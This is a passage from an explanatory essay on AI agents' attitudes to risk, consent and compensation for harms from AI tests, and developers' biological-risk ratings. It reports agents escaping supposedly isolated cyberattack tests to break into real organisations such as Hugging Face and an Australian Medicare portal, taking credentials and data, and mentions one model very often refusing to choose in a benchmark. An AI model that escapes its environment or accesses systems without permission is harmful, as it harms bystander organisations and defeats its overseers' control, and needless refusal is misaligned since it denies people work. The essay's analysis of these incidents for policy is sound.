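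Suppose a designer has to settle a hundred such cases in advance, all independent. Always choosing the first accident saves 100 people, while always choosing the second saves 150 on average, and Thoma puts the chance of it saving fewer than 100 at under 0.5 per cent. Insisting on the certain rescue therefore seems fine from the coordinator's standpoint but unreasonable from the designer's, although each rescue is the same.

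Engineers usually give an agent a measure of success and have it maximise the average score. This allows some kinds of caution. If a second £100 is worth less to someone than the first, the measure can reflect that, and the agent will sometimes choose a safe £100 over a gamble on £300. But the third person rescued matters as much as the first, so a measure that counts lives equally rules out the coordinator's caution. Thoma concludes that the standard approach tacitly adopts the designer's perspective.

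### A coin tossed a hundred times

The designer's argument is easiest to check with money. A fair coin wins 200 on heads and loses 100 on tails, for an average gain of 50. Many people would decline a single toss, because they don't want an even chance of losing 100. If the same person tosses the coin 100 times and gets k heads, the total is

200k − 100(100 − k) = 300k − 10,000

This averages 5,000 and is negative only if there are 33 heads or fewer, which happens about 0.04 per cent of the time. The rescue case has the same structure, since going to the second accident saves either two more people than the certain rescue or one fewer.

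The economist Paul Samuelson discussed a similar case in 1963. His main concern was that declining one toss but accepting a long series is hard to reconcile with standard decision theory. Thoma replies that nobody needs to be inconsistent here, because the user declines the single toss and the designer accepts the series.

The odds determine how quickly repetition removes the danger. Clatterbuck and colleagues use the example of a coin toss that wins $1,000 or loses $750. The average winnings approach $125 a toss, not the $250 they state. A hundred tosses still lose money overall about 7 per cent of the time.

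The calculation also assumes that the player can keep going while in debt. Someone who starts with 100, can't borrow and plays the first coin has about a 62 per cent chance of going broke at some point. With 500 to start, the chance is about 9 per cent. A large company can absorb early losses that would ruin one of its users, so a user may understand averages and still be cautious.

### When the tosses fall on different people

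A designer's hundred tosses are usually made for a hundred different users. The total is still 5,000 on average and almost certain to be positive, but about fifty people lose 100 each, and the winners don't compensate them. If everyone agreed beforehand to share the proceeds, each would receive about 50 with hardly any risk, and even a cautious person would have good reason to join. Without such an agreement, the 0.04 per cent chance of an overall loss applies only to the combined total, which no user receives. An agreement to share the proceeds also can't compensate anyone who dies.

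In the rescue case, the designer has a better argument that doesn't require adding up different people's gains. Suppose people don't know which accident they will be in, and each is equally likely to be any of the four victims. Each person's chance of survival is 25 per cent if the program always chooses the certain rescue and 37.5 per cent if it always gambles, so everyone has reason, ex ante, to want it to gamble. The argument works because the same people might be at either accident, and it would fail if one group were always at the first and another always at the second.

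The argument from repetition also works only if the tosses are independent, as Thoma stipulates. If the risks are correlated because every copy shares a flaw, one toss may in effect decide the result for everybody, and the chance of an overall loss is then 50 per cent. Even a 1 per cent chance of a fault that makes every toss lose means that the chance of an overall loss is at least 1 per cent, and adding more tosses only makes that loss larger. A designer in this position is much more like a single user facing a single gamble, but with far higher stakes, and has similar reasons to be cautious.

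### Who answers for the choice

Thoma thinks that either answer to the moral proxy problem has a serious drawback. Following users' attitudes to risk respects reasonable disagreement, and users are often the people who witness an accident and have to live with the memory. But if their caution leads to more deaths overall, it seems unfair to blame the designers who deferred to them. If designers instead choose what works best on average, users may be held responsible for a risk they would have refused. Sharing responsibility among everyone doesn't settle what the agent should do, because the parties first have to agree on whether they are deciding one case or thousands.

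People can be held responsible for risks that others chose. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian while a test driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supervising it. As Clatterbuck and colleagues recount, Uber had disabled an automatic braking system that federal investigators thought would probably have prevented the crash. Its replacement delayed hard braking by a second, partly to avoid false alarms, and the car warned Vasquez only 0.2 seconds before impact. The investigators concluded that the probable cause was that she was distracted by her phone, and prosecutors charged only her. But Uber had decided how to balance false alarms against late braking, and Vasquez believed the original system was still working.

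### Learned, chosen or fixed

Clatterbuck and colleagues list seven ways to set an agent's attitude to risk, ordered by how much control the developer keeps. At one end, the agent learns the user's attitude and copies it as closely as possible. In the middle, users choose from a menu of agents with different attitudes. At the other end, the developer gives every user the same agent with one fixed attitude. They think copying suits an agent that represents someone, for example by writing emails in their name, whereas an agent that is only a tool for getting good results can follow a strategy its user wouldn't have chosen.

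It is hard for an AI agent to copy how a person chooses between risks. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) reports an experiment in which 267 Americans made 13 choices between lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI agent. One agent was given a person's choices and another was given only the instructions, and both had to predict the person's next 13 choices. The agent given the choices was right 74 per cent of the time and the agent given the instructions 71 per cent, where guessing would give about 50. When people had to pick one of the two agents to act for them, they did no better than chance at picking the more accurate one.

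So even an agent that has watched its user choose will get about a quarter of very similar choices wrong. Real decisions may be harder to predict. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that people's answers about hypothetical lotteries change with the stakes and context, and don't reliably predict what they do. They have more confidence in asking people how willing they are to take risks in general. Ellis and Huang's result doesn't refute this, since their agents only had to predict choices about more lotteries.

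A menu requires less of the agent. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare it to the portfolios that investment firms offer. In one hypothetical comparison by the broker Charles Schwab, $10,000 invested from 1970 to 2014 grew to about $390,000 in a conservative portfolio and $892,000 in an aggressive one, but the aggressive portfolio's worst loss was 44 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for the conservative one. Someone with no training can understand that choice. *Agentic Enterprise* (2025) also favours a menu, with exploratory agents for users who accept high risks and conservative agents for other users.

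Developers can't leave everything to the user, however, because their duty of care requires reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. According to Clatterbuck and colleagues, a developer who releases an agent without testing how it handles risk is negligent, and one who knows the risk is unreasonable and releases it anyway is reckless. They recommend publishing each agent's track record and considering limits on what users may choose. A financial agent that put all its user's savings into lottery tickets might be too reckless to offer even to someone who wanted it.

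The developer's duty also depends on why people dislike risk. Suppose an agent secretly gambles a cautious woman's pension and wins. She has lost nothing if she cares only about the money, but if she also cares about not having her pension gambled, the agent has harmed her despite the profit. In that case, the developer should have made the agent follow her attitude to risk more closely.

Often the developer doesn't know the user's attitude to risk. The philosopher Lara Buchak holds that we should then assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. In her example, a carpool driver finds that the rear seatbelts are broken. She needs her passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but not to repair the belts first and arrive late. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that an overly cautious agent can deprive people of gains they would have wanted to pursue, and that treating a missed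 gain as less serious than a loss already assumes a good deal of risk aversion. The objection is convincing for investments, but it is weaker when the possible loss is somebody's life, and weaker still when that person had nothing to gain from the gamble.

### People the agent never consults

Clatterbuck and colleagues take the duty of care from a British court case, *Donoghue v Stevenson*. According to the passage they quote, we owe care to our neighbours, meaning anyone so closely affected by our acts that we ought to have them in mind. Neighbours can include a pedestrian as well as a customer, but a pedestrian hasn't chosen an agent from a menu, and no agent has learned her attitude to risk.

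One possible rule is to follow the user even when other people are at risk. Its defenders can say that human drivers already decide how careful to be around others, within the law. But a user can't accept a danger on a stranger's behalf. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a man who hates being late, and whose car calculates that driving 30 miles per hour over the limit gives him the best chance of arriving on time. Speeding lowers his risk of being late by putting other people in more danger. Developers could forbid such extremes, but they would need some other standard to set the limits. In a talk on the moral proxy problem, Thoma grants that stopping people from endangering others is not usually paternalistic, though she thinks it may be when the designer imposes one attitude to risk where several are reasonable.

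A second rule is to maximise the average outcome for everyone, but this ignores how gains and losses are divided. If the coin gamble is split so that the user wins 200 on heads and a neighbour loses 100 on tails, their combined total after a hundred tosses still averages 5,000, and the chance of an overall loss is still 0.04 per cent. But the user has gained about 10,000 and the neighbour has lost about 5,000. Repetition made the gamble safer for a person who took both the wins and the losses, but it turns the neighbour's possible loss into a practically certain one.

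The remaining rule is to be more cautious whenever outsiders may be hurt. It would protect the neighbour, and Buchak's principle supports it, because an agent seldom knows what risks a stranger would accept. But it can be unclear which option is more cautious. In another of Thoma's cases, a self-driving car approaches someone stumbling beside the road. Staying in its lane carries a 0.3 per cent chance of killing that person, while changing lanes carries a 0.1 per cent chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. Thoma expects many people would choose to stay in the lane to rule out killing two people. Across 100,000 such cases, staying in the lane would lead to about 300 deaths, compared with about 200 from changing lanes.

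A defender can reply that caution should mean protecting whoever is most exposed. The person by the road faces three times each passenger's risk, so the car should change lanes, which also leads to fewer deaths. But this reply doesn't help in the rescue case. The person at the first accident stands to lose a 100 per cent chance of rescue, while each of the three at the second stands to lose only a 50 per cent chance. Protecting the person with the most to lose would save 100 people instead of about 150, so more of the outsiders the rule is meant to protect would die.

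The rule of caution is most convincing when an agent would endanger outsiders for its user's benefit. When outsiders are at risk whatever the agent does, and any of them could as easily have been in another's place, it makes more sense to choose the option with the least expected harm. The user's own attitude to risk should then apply only to the user's own gains and losses. To separate the two, the agent must still recognise whom its actions affect, which is easier for a car approaching a pedestrian than for a program trading shares.

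### How current models handle risk

Language models, the systems behind chatbots and many AI agents, differ in how they treat gambles. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a certain payment of 5 to 15 tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. They then estimated the payment at which each model was indifferent between the two, with a lower payment meaning more risk aversion. This payment rose from 7.57 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which they count as risk-neutral. They think newer models are more likely to calculate the average payoff and choose by it.

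This brings the models closer to the designer's answer, though nobody has established that this answer is right. GPT-5.6 Sol largely treated each choice as a problem about numbers, even when the scenario included legal or moral constraints, which is worrying in an agent whose decisions may put outsiders at risk. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was more cautious and more sensitive to the setting, and Opus 5.5 was so cautious that it very often refused to choose. Refusing can also endanger outsiders, as the rescue case shows.

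Older results are mixed. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* that two models were more risk-averse than the people they were simulating. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that some models were more cautious than people and others strongly risk-seeking. A company that replaces the model inside its agent may therefore unintentionally change how much risk the agent takes.

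An agent can also be cautious because it overestimates the danger. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) proposes a way to separate a model's attitude to risk from its beliefs about the danger, by measuring how its decisions depend on the level of risk it perceives. This distinction matters when correcting an agent's behavior. If a self-driving car brakes too late because it underestimates the chance that someone will step into the road, making it more risk-averse may only hide the error.

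Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that their gambles all had even odds, whereas safety often depends on very unlikely disasters. They also warn that a model's answers about lotteries may not predict what it does as an agent. A model that is sensibly risk-neutral when 20 tokens are at stake might still be too willing to accept a one-in-a-million chance of killing a stranger, or might refuse useful work to avoid it.

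## AI agents that entered other organisations' systems: consent and compensation

Developers test AI agents before selling them. According to Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into hundreds of systems belonging to American and Australian companies and public bodies during such tests in 2026. The owners had not agreed to take part, and some found out about the break-ins only when a developer wrote to them.

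### What the agents took, and who was told

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 it discovered an intruder in its systems, which it disclosed on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials (the passwords and digital keys that the company's services use). The intruder was clearly an AI agent system, but Hugging Face did not know whose. The company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials, called in outside investigators and told the police.

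The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment that OpenAI (2026) called "highly isolated". On 20 July it connected the intrusion to this test, and by the next day it had told Hugging Face and the public. The agents had also got into four accounts on four other services, and OpenAI said it was notifying the owners. In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) added that the agents had obtained "limited private data" from Hugging Face and copied some private test material into a public dataset.

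In an internal test, OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. Early on 19 June, the agent broke into an Australian government portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's universal health insurance programme. It saw non-public material, including aggregate statistics and internal file names, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that the agent may also have affected three other Australian agencies, though this was unconfirmed at the time.

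OpenAI's delay in reporting the breach angered the Australian government more than the loss did. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), drawing on documents tabled in parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, but the company did not tell Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until 10 September. It emailed an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, where staff found the message a day and a half later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent. OpenAI said it had spent the weeks before notifying the agency checking the facts. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later apologised to members of parliament.

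Anthropic began checking its own records after OpenAI's July announcement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, the earliest in April, its Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations. The models had internet access, although Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation without it. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the firm that provided the test environment, knew that they had access.

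In the worst of the three intrusions, the models obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model took a security company's credentials and used them to reach more of the company's systems. In the third, a model compromised a company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic had found all three intrusions by 24 July and began notifying the organisations on 27 July. The first two it reached had not noticed the intrusions.

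These losses are small compared with the deaths in Connecticut and British Columbia. But the tests put many more organisations at risk than they harmed, because nobody had chosen where an escaped agent would go. One of Anthropic's models scanned about 9,000 potential targets before it entered one, and the result could have been much worse if that target had been a hospital.

### Subjects and bystanders

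Medical researchers generally need people's consent before trying a new drug on them. Volunteers must understand the risks, agree freely and remain able to withdraw. *Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public* (Millar and Heppner, 2023) argues that people exposed to risky AI systems deserve comparable protection. Millar and Heppner point out that even at the worst of the Covid pandemic, people would have thought it grossly irresponsible to release a vaccine widely and test its safety afterwards. Yet Tesla's customers have driven for years on public roads with software the company itself labels a test version. Facebook once altered the emotional tone of the posts it showed to 689,003 users to see whether their moods would change. The researchers said users had consented by accepting the site's data policy.

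Millar and Heppner want public tests to follow three principles from medical ethics. Testers should get informed consent from the people they expose, leave existing safeguards in place, and report harmful incidents so that outsiders can judge whether the test should continue.

The companies' tests had poor safeguards. Millar and Heppner cite Uber's decision to disable its test car's original braking system. OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their tests without protections that they put on released models. OpenAI later found that the ordinary ChatGPT set-up could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Measuring what a model could do if somebody got round such protections is a good reason to remove them, but it doesn't justify leaving the test unmonitored. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it has used since the incident would have alerted its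 security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

Reporting one incident can bring others to light. Anthropic looked for incidents because OpenAI had published one, and three more victims learned what had happened to them as a result. In the Medicare case, OpenAI knew about a weakness in a government system for about four weeks while the government didn't. Anyone else who found the weakness in that time could have used it too, so the delay in reporting it imposed a separate risk, which OpenAI could have ended at any time by calling the government.

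Consent is harder to apply to Hugging Face. The Facebook users were the subjects of an experiment, so the company could have asked for their consent. OpenAI was studying its own models, so Hugging Face was not a subject. It was more like a passenger on the same bus as a drug trial volunteer, and researchers don't ask those passengers for consent.

However, entering a system raises different problems from running a risk of entering one. Firms often hire experts to break into their own systems, so a developer that wants a real target can ask for one and accept a refusal. A rule against entering without permission therefore stops very little legitimate research. The rule also covers the Medicare case, where the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency before it turned to the portal. An owner who restricts access has already refused permission. But in July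 OpenAI decided to run a test that had some chance of getting out, and the people exposed to that chance could have been anybody with a computer on the internet.

### If everyone had a veto

Suppose that developers had to get consent from every organisation that an escaped agent might reach. If there are 9,000 of them, and each is 99.9 per cent likely to agree, the chance that all of them agree is

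0.999^9000 ≈ 0.012%

or about one in 8,000. In practice it would be lower, because any organisation that knew its refusal would stop the test could demand a large payment for agreeing. Even unanimous agreement would leave out the customers whose data those organisations hold. And consent is only as good as the information behind it. Before these tests, Anthropic would honestly have told everyone that its models had no access to the internet.

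A defender of testing can add that a veto doesn't keep anyone safe by itself. Developers test models for dangerous abilities to design protections before release, so one objector who blocks a test may expose everyone else to a model that nobody has examined. The objector could reply that the veto should also cover the release. That position is consistent, and people who want AI development to stop may welcome it, but it would let one person decide for everyone who might have benefited, which is hard to justify to them.

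Green (2023) observes in *Should AI Require Societal Informed Consent?* that drivers sign contracts when they buy self-driving cars, but nobody asks the bystanders whom the cars might hit. Since sending a detailed consent form to everyone in the United States would be "incredibly impractical", he wants elected governments, rather than companies' lawyers, to decide which risks society will accept.

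Green's proposal removes the individual veto by replacing each person's consent with a collective decision that may go against them. In these cases, it is also unclear which society should decide. OpenAI is an American company, and Australians can't vote on the rules for its tests. Their government is considering its own AI safety law for 2027, which may protect them in future but would come too late for this breach.

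Developers could also give notice without asking permission. If Hugging Face had known that OpenAI was about to run tests on attacking software, it could have watched its systems more closely, although it couldn't have stopped the tests. Notice gives people a chance to protect themselves, which is one of the things that make consent valuable. It would work best for a few likely targets, because thousands of organisations would soon stop reading weekly warnings. Even a single email about an actual breach went unread in Canberra for a day and a half.

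### Rights and the sealed test

A developer that believes its test is sealed off doesn't think it is exposing anyone to risk. Whether this belief excuses the developer depends on the evidence it had. An internal team at OpenAI had seen an agent use the internet without permission in late May, and in early July a surge of agent activity brought down part of the company's infrastructure. Engineers rebuilt it and the tests resumed. The people in charge of the repair did not understand the importance of what the internal team had seen, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warning signs.

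It seems fair to judge a company by what its staff collectively knew, since the company decides how they share information. By that standard, OpenAI had good reason to doubt the isolation before it resumed testing. Anthropic had no comparable warning, but it was somewhat like a person who fires a gun at a wall without checking who is behind it. It concedes that checking every connection beforehand would have helped to reveal the problem.

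Suppose a developer with better evidence reasonably puts the chance of an escape at one in a thousand, and an escaped agent would enter one of 10,000 organisations at random. Each organisation then has a one in ten million chance of being entered because of the test. Philosophers who believe in a right against risk disagree about whether this test infringes it.

Judith Jarvis Thomson held in *The Realm of Rights* (1990) that people have a right only against high risks. One in ten million is surely not high, so on her view the developer infringes nobody's right. But if the developer runs a thousand such tests a year, the chance of at least one escape is about 63 per cent, and each organisation's risk over the year is one in 10,000. The verdict may therefore depend on whether we judge the tests one at a time or together. Judging them one at a time can be very misleading. In Anthropic's figures,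 the rate was six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500, so almost any single run would have looked safe.

David McCarthy, who devised the case of the chemical in the river, concludes that every imposition of risk, however small, infringes a right. On this view, the hypothetical developer infringes 10,000 rights with each test, even if the agent never gets out. McCarthy's view does not rule out all imposition of risk, because he thinks good enough reasons can justify infringing a right. In his example, as Smith recounts it, someone who suddenly falls ill takes a life-saving drug from another person's supply because there is no time to ask. She infringes the owner's right to the drug but does nothing wrong.

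Critics object that if a craving for toast is enough to justify infringing a neighbour's right, the right can't matter much. This objection has less force against safety tests, which have a serious purpose. McCarthy's view also suits these cases because it requires developers to justify all the risk they impose. Anthropic may have had an excellent reason to test its models but no good reason to leave the connections unchecked. If so, the part of the risk that a simple check would have removed was unjustified.

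Smith's normalcy test depends instead on how much explanation the harm would need. An escape from a sealed test seems to need a lot, and both companies published long accounts of how it happened.

The only part of Anthropic's case that needs much explaining is the open connection, which everyone thought was closed. Once it was open, it was unsurprising that models instructed to break into a system, with no limits on where to look, broke into real ones. OpenAI's agents had already got onto the internet once, so a second escape needed less explanation than the first. On Smith's account, the tests after the July repair were therefore closer to Russian roulette than to making toast, even if the new barriers had made an escape less probable.

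This captures something that the percentages miss, but it is difficult to use in advance. Investigators also write reports on normal accidents to prevent the next one, so a long report doesn't prove that an accident was abnormal. What counts as normal also changes as models improve. An escape that would have surprised engineers in 2024 may need little explanation now, so a developer can't rely on last year's judgement.

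In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked what a community should do about acts that might violate someone's rights. It could forbid a risky act and punish it even when no harm follows. It could also permit the act if the agent compensates those who are harmed, or only if the agent compensates everyone exposed to the risk. Nozick's main argument for prohibition is that permitting such acts would cause fear. If people could break each other's arms whenever they paid for it, everyone would live in fear, including those whose arms were never broken and who therefore received nothing.

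People don't fear a secret test until it goes wrong, but since the summer of 2026 any organisation with private records has had some reason to fear such tests and to spend money on stronger defences. If OpenAI compensated only Hugging Face, the other organisations would bear those costs themselves. Paying everyone exposed to the risk would be fairer in principle, but the payments would be absurdly small. If a break-in costs its victim $1 million, a one-in-ten-million risk of a break-in is worth ten cents, which is less than it would cost to send the payment.

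Nozick adds that people who forbid a risky activity that is a normal and important part of life may owe compensation to those they stop. Someone with epilepsy who is forbidden to drive should get help with transport, but someone forbidden to play Russian roulette on others should get nothing. Smith doubts that custom can matter so much, since playing roulette on innocent people would be no better if it became an established practice. The same goes for testing attack software without proper barriers, however common it has become among AI developers.

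### Paying afterwards

If developers can't ask everyone for consent first, they might at least pay the people they harm. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, and its staff worked around the clock. In its July statement, OpenAI offered to help with the investigation and to give Hugging Face access to OpenAI's models for defence, but didn't mention money.

*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed, 1972) distinguishes two kinds of legal protection. A property rule protects a house, so nobody may take it without agreeing a price with the owner. A liability rule applies to most accidents, so the person who causes the damage pays a sum that a court decides. Replacing consent with compensation means moving from a property rule to a liability rule.

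Victims can lose a good deal when compensation replaces consent, even if they are fully compensated. Suppose an intrusion costs Hugging Face $1 million, and OpenAI learns something worth $10 million from it. Full compensation puts Hugging Face back where it started and leaves OpenAI $9 million ahead. If OpenAI had needed permission, Hugging Face could have asked for a share or refused altogether. Nozick saw this as a reason not to permit every violation that the violator can pay for.

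Compensation also can't undo some losses, since no payment can make private data secret again once strangers have copied it. And victims can't claim for intrusions they never discover. At least two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered would probably have been unable to claim if the company hadn't told them about the intrusions.

Compensation is a poor substitute for consent to a deliberate act. Someone who takes a car without permission and leaves its full price on the drive has still stolen it. Compensation works better as a condition for imposing risks, because it is often impossible to get agreement beforehand. The law sometimes requires payment even from people who acted rightly. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Company* (1910), a crew kept their ship tied to a dock during a storm, and the waves drove the ship against the dock. The Supreme Court of Minnesota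 thought the crew had acted prudently but still made the shipowner pay $500 for the damage.

Most people would agree with that judgement, and Endörfer argues that ex ante contractualism can't explain it. In his example of air travel, falling debris hits Jeb, the Amish farmer, who loses an arm. Rahul Kumar, who defends the ex ante view, says that a principle that permits flights should also give people in Jeb's position a right to compensation. Endörfer replies that the theory can support only compensation discounted for how unlikely the injury was, and he calls this the callousness objection.

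The result could be callous. Suppose, using figures that are not Endörfer's, that $500,000 would fairly compensate someone for losing an arm. Jeb's one-in-a-million risk of that loss is then worth 50 cents. If the airlines paid 50 cents in advance to each of the ten million people in his position, they would meet every ex ante complaint in full and owe Jeb nothing more when he woke up in hospital. Compensating only the ten or so people who are injured would cost about the same, $5 million.

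Kumar's side could reply that everyone at risk has reason to prefer the second scheme. Half a million dollars matters far more to somebody who has lost an arm than 50 cents does to anybody, so anyone choosing in advance would want the money to go to the victims. That is a good argument for giving the $5 million to the victims if it is spent, but it doesn't show that anybody has to spend it.

To show that, ex ante contractualists have to compare the complaints of the people at risk with those of the people who would pay. If a billion passengers share the bill, each pays half a cent. Jeb's 50-cent complaint is stronger than any of theirs, so he should be compensated. But if the bill falls on 10,000 shareholders, each pays $500, their complaints are a thousand times stronger than his, and the airline may leave him uncompensated. It is odd that Jeb's claim depends on how many people share the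 cost, and this is especially awkward in the case of AI developers, where one company imposes the risk and would have to pay the whole bill.

Frick's decomposition test offers a better reply. Refusing to compensate Jeb is a separate step, taken after the accident, when he has certainly lost an arm. His complaint is then very large and no longer discounted. But the same would be true if he had lost his arm to a falling branch. The test may explain why people who can easily help Jeb should do so, but it doesn't explain why the airlines in particular owe him anything.

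Ex post contractualists have no such difficulty, because they give Jeb's complaint its full weight from the start. Endörfer thinks compensation also makes their view less prohibitive than its critics suppose. Compensating Jeb weakens his complaint, so some activities that would be wrong without compensation may be permissible with it. This partly answers the charge that their view would prohibit air travel. Compensation does little for people who die, since the money can go only to their families.

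The argument for compensating Hugging Face is simpler and doesn't depend on which version of contractualism is right. Endörfer is concerned with socially useful risks that people may impose if they take care, but OpenAI ignored signs that its barriers were failing. Anyone who thinks careless people should pay for the damage they do can conclude that OpenAI owes Hugging Face compensation for all its costs.

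### Near misses and disasters too large to insure

Compensating victims afterwards also requires someone who can afford it. A company worth $1 trillion can't cover the damages from a $10 trillion disaster, and no insurer will promise to cover them instead. The threat of being sued therefore gives developers too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes, because once the damages exceed what a company is worth, a larger disaster costs it nothing extra.

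In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages when an AI system does limited harm in a way that reveals a risk of something far worse. Punitive damages are payments beyond the victim's own loss, usually awarded because the defendant was malicious or reckless. Weil would not require malice or recklessness in these cases. The developer would have to pay for the risk of a catastrophe after a near miss, because nobody could make it pay after the catastrophe itself.

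In simplified form, let q be the chance that a system causes a catastrophe, L the part of the loss that the developer could never pay, and p the chance of a near miss that leads to a lawsuit. The punitive damages should be

D = (q × L) / p

The developer pays D with probability p, so its expected payment is q × L, the expected harm it would otherwise ignore. If q is one in a million and L is $10 trillion, the expected uncovered loss is $10 million. If the probability of a near miss is one in a hundred, the developer should pay $1 billion for each one, on top of ordinary compensation. A developer that can cheaply reduce the risk of a catastrophe then has a financial reason to do so, even though it will probably never cause one.

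OpenAI called the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot", which is close to what Weil has in mind. A plaintiff could argue that agents able to enter one company's systems against their developer's wishes might just as easily have entered a power company's. OpenAI could answer that its agents were only looking for the solutions to a test and had no reason to enter a power company's systems. A court would have to decide how likely the worse outcome was.

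The proposal's most serious weakness is that nobody knows the probability q. If it is one in ten million, the right charge is $100 million, and if it is one in 100,000, the right charge is $10 billion. Expert witnesses could defend either figure. Weil can fairly reply that the present system treats q as zero, since it charges developers nothing for the uncovered part, and that zero is probably further from the truth than a rough estimate.

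American law is a second obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that punitive damages more than nine times the victim's loss would seldom be constitutional. If Hugging Face lost $1 million, that suggests a limit of about $9 million, far below $1 billion. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the court added that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit, and nearly everyone at risk from a catastrophe is outside it. Legislators might avoid these limits by creating a separate penalty. Paying it into a public fund would also answer the complaint that Weil's scheme gives one plaintiff a fortune for a danger that everybody faced.

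Large penalties for near misses also give developers a reason to hide them. Anthropic discovered intrusions that its victims had missed, and it told them within days. If each intrusion could have cost it $1 billion, its lawyers might have advised against reading the 141,006 transcripts. A workable law would have to require developers to look for incidents and report them, and charge much less to those that come forward. It would also have to keep developers from lowering their bills by preventing only the near misses, since stopping a model's small, embarrassing break-ins doesn't necessarily make a disaster less likely. Some disasters may also happen without a near miss, and Weil's charge would then come too late.

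Insurance could put a price on the danger earlier. Weil also favours requiring developers to carry liability insurance, because insurers would then risk their own money on their judgement of how safe a system is. A developer that no insurer would cover couldn't run its test or release its model. This would give insurers something like a veto, but unlike a bystander who refuses consent, an insurer loses money when it refuses good business.

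However, an insurer considers only the losses it might have to pay. If the law requires $10 billion of cover, the premium reflects the chance of losses up to $10 billion, but nothing above that. Weil's punitive damages could account for the larger losses if insurers had to cover them too, because the premium would then include the charge for risking a catastrophe. But California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, doesn't let insurers cover punitive damages, so its legislature would have to change the rule.

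To get some of the missing numbers, Carpenter (2026) suggests in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the US government require insurers to price hypothetical cases of the most severe AI risks, as it has done for years with terrorist attacks. These estimates would be fairer than those that experts produce for a trial, because no company would yet know whether it would be the defendant.

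Insurers' estimates would probably be more reliable for L, the size of the loss, than for q, its probability. An insurer can roughly estimate the cost of a city losing electricity for a month, but it has no record of AI disasters from which to calculate how often that will happen. Even so, a rough price set before a test gives the developer a reason to check its barriers while it can still prevent harm. The method fails for a catastrophe that leaves nobody alive to make a claim, because insurers would never have to pay for it and a premium based on their expected costs would include nothing for that risk.

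## Help with biological weapons: one small chance of mass death

OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models that they think could help somebody prepare a biological weapon, although they try to block requests for such help. The most likely result is that nobody dies, but a single attack could kill a large share of the people alive. Cars and chatbots, by contrast, mostly harm people one at a time, and with enough users some deaths become practically certain. A biological attack that killed millions of people would also cost far more than any developer or insurer could pay.

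### The developers' own ratings

ChatGPT agent can research a question in many steps, operate a web browser and run code, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI rated "High" for biological risk. A model gets that rating if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could do this but had "chosen to take a precautionary approach", and it switched on the safeguards that go with the rating. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, called this kind of precaution essential in *Risky Business*. It is hard to disagree, because definitive evidence might come only from an attack.

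Anthropic defines two capability thresholds for chemical and biological (CB) weapons. A model with CB-1 capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model with CB-2 capabilities could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, places the model above CB-1 but below CB-2. Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", that is, make them more capable. It therefore released the model to the public as Claude Fable 5, which blocks high-risk work in biology, and gave a small number of trusted partners Mythos 5 with the relevant safeguards lifted.

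Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, also gives the model a CB-1 rating but not a CB-2 rating. Opus 5.5 shared several weaknesses that had counted against a CB-2 rating for Mythos 5.1, the model before it. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists a change to the threshold for novel weapons, so the June and September ratings may use different definitions.

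Both companies are judging products that they want to sell. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the verdict on Mythos 5.1, urged Anthropic to conduct independent risk assessments and to develop new tests with outsiders. The ratings describe how much a model could help somebody who wanted a weapon. They don't give the probability of an attack, which also depends on how many people would try and what else they would need.

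### A trial with 153 novices

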